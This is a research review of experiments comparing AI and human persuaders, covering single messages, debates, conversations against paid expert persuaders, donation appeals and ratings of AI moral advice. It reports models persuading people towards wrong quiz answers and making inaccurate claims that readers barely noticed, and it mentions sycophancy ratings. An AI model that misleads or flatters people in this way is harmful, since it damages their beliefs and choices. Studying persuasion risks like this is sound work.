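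Part of the variation comes from combining different kinds of comparison. The paper lists seven comparisons of single messages and five of conversations. Most measure attitudes, but one measures intentions and another measures whether people went along with the persuader's answer in a quiz. The two from the vaccination study measure perceived persuasiveness, and its AI messages had passed a screening that its human messages had not. A tie across all these comparisons therefore doesn't quite show that single AI-written and human-written messages change attitudes equally.

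Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of AI model, the format and the topic explained why results varied between studies. None made a significant difference on its own, but a statistical model combining all three seemed to explain 82% of the variation. In that model, AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse relative to people in single messages than in conversations.

They warn that the combined model may overfit, meaning that it may match chance patterns in these studies and so predict new ones badly. The risk is high because the 12 comparisons include only seven different combinations of model, format and topic. With six adjustable numbers, the combined model would fit almost any seven averages well.

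The effects of model, format and topic are also hard to separate. All the Claude results come from conversations and all the GPT-3 results from single messages. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages about health. To separate format from topic, the combined model relies on the difference between health and politics in the GPT-3 studies. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The comparison of formats includes eight single-message results, one more than the list of studies contains, so the analysis may have put one conversation in the wrong group.

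### Newer models

The newest model in the meta-analysis is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the broadest test of single messages, which covered 24 models, included none from after 2024. That test, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), attributed the advantage of larger models mainly to their staying coherent and on topic.

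Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues report the most recent single-message experiment in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). They ran it in June 2026 with 7,996 UK readers, using texts from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, which were current models in mid-2025. Each writer had listed their reasons for a political opinion as bullet points and then written a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model turned the same bullet points into another paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers in the main study changed the AI text only 23% of the time, usually very slightly, so most of these texts were almost entirely the model's.

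This test matched the texts unusually closely. It used 400 pairs of paragraphs, one written by AI and one by a human, and both paragraphs in a pair gave the same opinion and the same basic reasons. Readers moved 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's opinion after reading the AI paragraphs than after reading the human ones.

The researchers had chosen 200 pairs in which earlier readers had very different impressions of the two texts and their authors, and 200 in which the impressions were similar. The AI led by 2.9 points in the first group and had no detectable lead in the second. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from AI changing how the writer appears, for example by making them seem more confident or better informed.

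The quality of the human writing could also explain the result. In the researchers' main study, the model changed readers' impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the pairs with the largest differences may mostly be those with the weakest human texts, where the model may have had more to improve. The writers were also explaining an opinion, with no prize for changing anyone's mind. The researchers left out pairs whose writers clearly preferred their own version, which may have favoured the AI. The AI's 1.4-point lead over these writers could easily disappear against a good columnist.

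No single-message test of models from late 2026 seems to have been published yet. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive than expert persuaders in text conversations, but that lead may not carry over to single messages, because writing faster doesn't let a model include more information when both sides are limited to 200 words.

### Complex wording, moral language and structure

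AI and human messages differ in fairly consistent ways, even when they are equally persuasive. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared the Opus arguments from Anthropic's experiment with the human ones. Bai et al. and Caffier et al. compared the AI and human texts from their own studies. In the table, AI figures come first, and d is the difference measured in standard deviations.

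| Feature | Policy messages (Bai and colleagues) | Arguments on 56 claims (Carrasco-Farré) | Donation posts (Caffier and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school grade needed to read the text | 12.3 and 11.1 | 13.3 and 12.2 | AI higher (d = 1.2 and 1.1) |
| Moral language | Not reported | 12.1 and 9.9 moral terms per text | AI higher (d = 0.9 and 1.1) |
| Emotional tone | No clear difference | No clear difference | AI more positive (d = 1.2 and 1.0) |
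| Length in words | 237 and 200 | About 250 requested from both | 36 and 39 (trained writers), 36 and 30 (public) |

In the first two sets, the AI texts were about one school grade harder to read than the human texts. Opus used words such as "dignity", "suffering" and "protect" much more often than people did, and used "love" and "country" less often. GPT-3 almost never wrote "I" in its policy messages and used "we" more often than the human writers did.

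Carrasco-Farré's word counts are all multiples of three, which suggests that the analysis counted each argument once for every person who read it. If so, it treated about 400 texts as nearly 1,200, which makes the differences less certain than they look. The differences in reading level and overall moral language are large enough to remain clear after correcting for this, but some of the smaller ones may not be.

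These comparisons show how the texts differ, but not that the differences persuade anyone. Earlier research mostly found that simpler text persuades better, so difficult wording could even be making the AI's text less persuasive while something else makes up for it. Carrasco-Farré raises this possibility but makes no claim about causes. Length alone can't explain the donation results, because the AI posts beat both longer and shorter human ones.

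Bai and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference can be explained by another. Readers thought the AI messages' authors used more facts and sounder logic, and each impression accounted for about 0.4 points in the AI's favour. They thought the human authors were more original, which accounted for about 0.7 points in the humans' favour. These opposite advantages could produce a tie. But the researchers did not assign the impressions at random, so readers may have thought better of an author's logic because the message had already convinced them.

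The evidence on structure is thinner. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, had 62 students ask ChatGPT for an argument about either care robots for the elderly or a four-day working week. The 31 texts on robots mostly followed one plan: an introduction with the thesis, four paragraphs of argument and a conclusion repeating the thesis. Most opened with a clause beginning with "As", such as "As populations age worldwide". The students often accepted the benefits ChatGPT described, but their ethical worries remained or grew. The study had no human-written texts for comparison, so it can't show whether a tidy structure gives AI an advantage. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' main study did rate AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than human ones, on scales of 0 to 100.

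Anthropic's study comes closest to an experimental test of causes, because its four prompts varied how the model argued. Logical reasoning and evidence were more persuasive than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was false. But each prompt changed many features of the text at once, so the result is better evidence for the effect of a general style of argument than for the effect of any particular feature. None of these studies varied complex wording, moral language or paragraph order on its own. To test wording, researchers could rewrite an AI message in plainer words, keep its facts and arguments, and randomly assign readers to one of the two versions. They could test moral language and paragraph order in the same way.

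## Conversations: AI persuaders against human persuaders

In a conversation, people can object, ask questions or change the subject, and the persuader can respond to their actual doubts, which the writer of a leaflet has to guess. Recent AI models have become more persuasive in conversation than even expert human persuaders, probably because they supply far more information in the time available.

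### How the tests work

A website usually assigns each arriving participant at random to a human persuader or a model. The two exchange typed messages for perhaps ten minutes, and the participant rates a claim before and after the conversation.

Matching participants with persuaders for live conversations causes problems that a test of leaflets doesn't have. Participants may have to wait for a human persuader but not for a model, and if some give up waiting, the two groups may no longer be comparable. Blinding is also weaker, because even if researchers don't say who is at the other end, participants can guess that a 300-word reply arriving within a second came from a model.

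### Conversations and single messages

In their *Science* experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, a gain of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.6 points, or 52%.

Conversations can also change how people donate. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked Americans twice to split $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. Between the two choices, participants discussed the decision with a model that argued for the malaria charity, read a fixed AI message arguing for it, or had a control conversation. The later paper on the experiment, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, covers 1,949 people. Compared with the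 control group, the persuasive conversation raised donations to the malaria charity by 45.9% and the message raised them by 28.7%.

These are relative increases. If the control group had given the malaria charity 40 cents of the dollar, the message would have raised that to about 51 cents and the conversation to about 58, which is 13% more than after the message. The whole dollar went to charity in every case, so the experiment measured where people gave, not how much they gave.

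A cancer-screening trial found no clear advantage for conversation with an AI over a single AI-written message. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. Some read patient information written by experts, some read a message from GPT-4.1, and some talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people put their own reasons for change into words. Compared with reading a short story, the expert text raised people's intention to take a stool test by 7.5 points out of 100, the AI message by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. For colonoscopy, neither form of AI did better than the expert text.

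The chatbot was 0.9 points more persuasive than the AI message, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. The plausible range for the difference, −3.1 to 4.8 points, includes the 3-point advantage from the *Science* experiments, so the two results don't conflict. Motivational interviewing may also have made the chatbot less persuasive, since asking for people's views before arguing was the least persuasive of the eight strategies in the *Science* experiments.

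*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in Hebrew. Two hundred people answered five yes-or-no policy questions. They then read short paragraphs by GPT-4 or another person, or chatted with one of them on Telegram. The four groups changed between 18% and 24% of their answers, with no significant difference between them. But with 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more. It also had no control group, and its main measure counted every changed answer, including any that moved away from the persuader's view.

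Conversation probably persuades more than a short message, at least on politics. None of these experiments shows whether the replies themselves are the reason, because people who had a conversation usually also saw more text and spent more time on the subject. Researchers could test this by showing some people the transcript of somebody else's conversation, which would contain just as much text but would answer another person's objections.

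### GPT-4 in debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 debates with 900 people, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned each person a random side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent also saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after debating for about ten minutes.

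The researchers measured persuasion in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1, or 1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without the personal data, the odds were only 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

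The paper originally concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, based on a significant difference between the versions with and without it (P = 0.04). An *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error and raised the P value to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Personal data may still have helped, since the estimated gain in odds is 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from a 2.9% loss to a 127.6% gain. The *Science* experiments are better evidence because they were far larger, and they found only a very small gain from personalisation.

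People also had to argue for their assigned side, which tends to harden opinions. In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to agree more with their assigned side after the debate. Someone chatting with a model has no side to defend and may be easier to persuade.

### Claude against paid persuaders

Human persuaders may do badly in experiments because they have little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid them for success. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were paid for correct answers. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right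 or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the truth, and lowered it almost twice as much as they did when arguing for a falsehood. Claude may have had more room to lower accuracy than to raise it, because people who already get 70% right can't improve very much.

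In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, people gave the answer it argued for about as often as people did with the human persuaders. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the researchers reused the human results from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

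Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. The lead started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question, because Claude's success rate dropped while the humans' stayed the same. The drop came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people trusted Claude less after noticing that it had made a mistake.

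### AI against expert persuaders

Neither experiment included people who were especially good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues set out to find such people and motivate them strongly to win. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion.

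The first three experiments covered ten UK policy positions. People rated their agreement on three 0-to-100 scales before and after a conversation, which typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all using the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

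| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Incentive | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Ordinary online workers | Basic rate of £12 an hour | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | Tiered cash prizes | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who chose their issues, researched them and had about five practice conversations | £1,000 cash bonuses | 4.6 pp |
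| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 career conversations, who got the issues seven days ahead | £140 an hour and tiered cash prizes | 5.9 pp |

In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. In the third, the canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. A lead of about 5 points therefore made the AI roughly one and a half to two times as persuasive as the experts.

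The results make it unlikely that even the best individual human persuaders beat the AI. Within each group, the standard deviation between human persuaders was only about 0.7 points, so the best of the 56 debaters would be less than 2 points above the debaters' average, well short of the AI.

The humans' choice of style doesn't explain why they lost, either. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI beat them by 6.0 points.

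Slightly more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with the AI in the first two experiments. The AI's lead remained when the researchers made unfavourable assumptions about those who had left.

Some of the rules put the humans at a disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner would have prepared answers to paste in. The canvassers also worked in text, although canvassing usually relies on speech. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may have slowed the humans and that people may persuade better by voice, on video or face to face.

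They list other limits too. Everyone being persuaded had volunteered for a paid online study, and other people might react differently. The persuaders were strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or family doctor. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might also do better than the human persuaders in the study.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

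In the second experiment, debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still won by 4.1 points.

Coaching may have helped a little. When the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead was 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters, compared with 4.1 over the coached ones. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across experiments.) But the coached and uncoached debaters took part in different experiments, so other differences between those experiments may have affected the gap.

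The researchers then limited the AI to about the same delay and message length as the uncoached debaters. Normally, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words per message after a delay of 95 seconds. Over six turns, that is about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater.

Getting the length right took some work because the models didn't follow word limits exactly. The researchers reset the requested length each day using this formula:

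next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words.

The AI was 4.2 points less persuasive when limited to human speed and length, which put it level with the coached debaters. Its advantage over them therefore seems to come from how much it can write rather than from better arguments line by line, and in practice a campaign has no reason to limit its AI this way. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which matters more.

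### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the limited version about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in the average effect on opinions (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as good among the human groups alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between human and AI persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero.

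Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. The limited AI made about a third as many claims and lost 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points for each doubling in the number of claims.

Ratings from the people being persuaded fit this explanation. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt by only 6 or 7 points.

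The R² doesn't prove that claims change minds, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Groups that made more claims also tended to write more words and reply faster, and any of these could be responsible. When the researchers put words and claims into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger link with persuasion, which is some evidence for their effect but not proof. The experiment that slowed the AI did use random assignment, so it is good evidence that the amount or speed of writing matters. It can't show that facts caused the difference, because the slowed AI also wrote less of everything else.

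The 0.89 describes 13 group averages, in which most of the differences between individuals have cancelled out. It doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

Earlier experiments fit this explanation less well. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents, only one or two sentences at each stage, but still beat them when it had personal data. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, but word count had no clear effect when they analysed it together with other features of the text. Only Claude's use of words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", helped explain its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that their AI used such words less often than the human persuaders did. Perhaps confidence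 matters more in a quick quiz with one right answer, and information matters more on a policy question.

If claims do change minds, each one could add a little, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Researchers could test whether claims change minds by having a model write messages of the same length at the same speed, with a few checkable claims for some people and many for others.

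### False claims

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

People also seemed barely able to tell when a persuader gave them false information. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, though others were more accurate, and people who talked with the less accurate models probably didn't notice.

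In the quiz, by contrast, people became less willing to follow Claude, perhaps because many already knew some of the answers and could tell when it argued for a wrong one. Few people can check a figure about immigration or housing from memory, and the policy conversations included dozens of claims in 14 minutes.

This doesn't mean that lying is a good strategy, since telling a model to make things up brought no gain in the *Science* experiments.

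### Raising money

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a task that favoured the humans. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked well in the petition study. After the conversation, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

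Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

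People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every measure, including empathy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone who has just been convinced may rate all of the conversation favorably, so these scores can't show which techniques worked. The £1 bonus was also a small sum that people had only just received, and they may be harder to persuade when asked for a monthly payment from their own account.

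### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

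At the follow-up, only the AI's effect was still distinguishable from zero. Its lead over the human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to answer the follow-up as those who had talked with a person, so different dropout rates are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

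A lasting effect also makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because someone who was being polite would have little reason to give the same answer ten months later.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, compared with the 14% observed. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

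The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months later, people from the fundraising experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI or a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group. A charity would probably have to ask again to get the same increase, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

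## Moral judgements and ethical advice: AI-written against human-written

Readers usually rate moral advice from recent language models at least as highly as advice from people, including professional columnists. It is much harder to show whether the advice is sound.

### Scoring without an answer key

A fact-checker can look up how well a vaccine works, but not whether someone should tell their sister about her husband's affair, so most researchers rely on readers' ratings of moral texts. Some ask readers whether they agree with the text, which favours popular verdicts. For example, most people think it is wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others, so a text with that verdict will be rated highly even if its reasons are poor.

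Tests of reasoning steps, such as *MOREBENCH*, don't require a particular verdict, but their scores depend on which experts wrote the list of points to cover. Researchers can also measure whether advice changes the reader's judgement, which shows how much influence the advice has but not whether it improved the reader's view.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that someone who reads a dilemma quickly may reject an answer that a professional ethicist reached after long thought. A low score would then reflect the rater's quick reading more than the quality of the advice.

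### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a person's. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than the person, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which the judges say which answers are more moral and the machine passes if its answers do at least as well. The result depends heavily on which person the machine is compared with, since a machine that passes against a careless person could fail against a thoughtful one.

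Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran simplified forms of both versions with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They used ten short scenarios, some describing moral wrongs, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, and others describing breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The writers explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong.

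The human passages came from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Two trained raters chose the best one for each scenario. A passage had to be at least 150 characters long and give at least one moral reason, and the raters also scored its quality and how far they agreed with it. The researchers took GPT-4's first answer to each question, with a limit of 600 characters. The difference in selection favoured the humans, although the students were beginners. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the human passages 324.

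In the final sample, 286 American adults compared the passages in pairs without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each quality, they chose one passage or said they had no preference. The table shows the average number of pairs, out of ten, in which a person chose GPT-4's passage, minus the average number in which they chose the human one.

| Quality | GPT-4's lead, out of ten pairs |
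|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Reader agrees more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| Written by a better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.1 (not significant) |

A lead of 1.2 is modest. Someone who chose GPT-4 as more virtuous in five pairs and the student in four, with no preference in the tenth, would have a lead of 1. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but their statistic (r = 0.64) reflects how consistently people favoured GPT-4 rather than by how much.

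Only seven people suspected a non-human author before the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. After that, people identified the computer's passage 71% of the time on average, and 80% of them were right in more than half the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, although it passed the comparative one. The researchers suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may have helped people identify them, though 70% of participants also mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

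Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, measured how much people agreed with moral judgements from humans and from AI. Thirty people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, gave a verdict on whether an action was appropriate in each of 60 scenarios, with an explanation. Another 153 people then said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the explanation. In scenarios with no moral issue, they agreed more with the human answers (d = 0.58). In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as the footbridge dilemma, they agreed more with the AI answers (d = 0.49), although when the two models were tested separately, the difference was significant only for davinci-003.

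Davinci-003's verdicts may explain much of that lead. It gave verdicts in favor of direct harm even less often than the human writers did, and most people dislike it. Half of the agreement score came from the yes-or-no verdict, so the model could have scored well by giving the popular answer more consistently, even if its reasoning was no better.

### Professional advice columnists

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, compared GPT-4 with professionals, a harder baseline than undergraduates. They randomly selected 50 questions from ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby and Miss Manners, and kept GPT-4's first reply to each. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, without knowing where either came from.

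GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with 400 new people and answers of nearly equal length. GPT-4's answers did better on every question in both surveys. The test statistics for the second survey imply that about 73% of people thought GPT-4's answer was better overall. About 77% found it more complete, 75% more balanced, 74% more helpful and 69% more empathetic.

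People could not tell which answer came from GPT-4 (54% were right in the first survey and 49% in the second), but 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer a question of their own. The columnists had a different job from GPT-4, because a newspaper column has to entertain thousands of readers as well as help the person asking for advice. A short, witty reply can do that job well and still score lower on completeness and balance.

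Dillion, Mondal and colleagues used a philosopher as their baseline in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), but their first study, with 501 adults, compared GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgements with those of ordinary Americans. People rated the model's explanations as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the differences as small.

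In the second study, 900 people rated advice that GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, gave on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using GPT-4 and 20 of Appiah's columns that came out after its release. They also gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, so that the two sets of advice would be similar in style.

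People who rated one piece of advice at a time for usefulness scored GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than the human-written advice on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. Other people saw both pieces of advice and picked the more useful one. Neither group knew who had written the advice.

| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
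| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts (academics and clergy) | 55.5% |

Only 11 experts made these choices, and the plausible range for the result is about 34% to 75%, so it can't show whether experts prefer GPT-4, Appiah or neither. In a later experiment, 212 people recruited online made the same blind choice and picked GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time.

GPT-4 seems to have done worse on some everyday questions. For four of the 20 dilemmas, people were less inclined to choose AI after reading its advice than others had been before seeing any. One of the four was about moving someone's unattended beach gear. In these cases, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

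### Newer models

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with replies from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The 161 raters, whose jobs involved giving advice, such as teaching, counselling or human resources, rated four anonymous replies to each post. One came from each model and two came from Reddit, including the reply with the most votes. The posts were more about habits and motivation than right and wrong, but they also had no agreed answers.

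Raters ranked advice from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top Reddit reply. The models' lead grew when raters imagined the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 for effectiveness, clarity, support and personalisation, and raters were more willing to ask it for advice again.

GPT-5 did better only on sycophancy, which raters scored by how far a reply seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with giving objective guidance. This score can reflect obvious flattery, but a rater who sees only one side's question can't tell whether the model would support whichever side of a quarrel was asking. The small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on moral arguments still did this.

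In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find alternatives to the two options in a dilemma. They asked for two kinds of alternative, each about 25 words at most. A compromise keeps an important aim from each option. A reframed alternative changes the problem, for example by bringing in a new principle or another person whose interests matter. For someone deciding whether to report a friend for cheating, a compromise might be to give the friend a week to confess. A reframed alternative might be to ask the school to let any student who cheated confess and retake the exam.

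People with graduate-level education wrote alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and so did several models. Evaluators compared a sample of 100 in pairs. The table shows each source's win rate (the share of comparisons it won), averaged over its three opponents.

| Criterion | Human | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise, overall | 29.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
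| Compromise, feasibility | 33.3% | 49.8% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Reframed, overall | 23.7% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Reframed, moral acceptability | 27.5% | 65.5% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Reframed, feasibility | 43.0% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 33.8% |

The human-written alternatives did clearly worse overall, but the reframed ones were about as feasible as GPT-5's and more feasible than Qwen's. A clever reframing of a conflict can be hard to put into practice. The human writers needed only enough English to complete the task, so language may explain part of the overall gap.

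Three philosophy specialists used checklists based on three ethical theories to score 80 reframed alternatives by GPT-5 and 80 by human writers. GPT-5 outscored the human writers on all three: 92.6 to 76.9 out of 100 on duties, 85.0 to 73.8 on consequences and 89.1 to 72.7 on virtue.

This advantage almost disappeared when people chose an action. In another part of the study, five people per dilemma chose between the two original options and two new ones, a compromise and a reframed alternative. The most popular choice was one of the new options in 60.4% of dilemmas when a person had written them and in 62.2% when GPT-5 had. This is only a rough comparison, because the two groups covered different dilemmas and the researchers had filtered GPT-5's options. But when 15 language models were given the same choices, they picked the new options 41.0% of the time when people had written them and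 82.0% when GPT-5 had. Automated judges might therefore favour AI-written text much more than human readers would.

### Influence without an argument

Highly rated advice doesn't always influence people. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the AI's advice far above human advice but gave no more money. Advice can also influence people without giving reasons.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022, soon after its release. Some people saw the recommendation with an argument for it, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers told some people that the advice came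 from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought pushing was right.

| Named source | Recommendation | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |

Averaged over the two named sources, the gap between the "push" and "don't push" groups was 50 points with an argument and 56.5 without one. Based on the rounded figures, the argument plausibly changed the gap by between about −16 and +3 points, so it is unlikely to have helped much. Yet people did notice the arguments, since those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at an average of 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without one.

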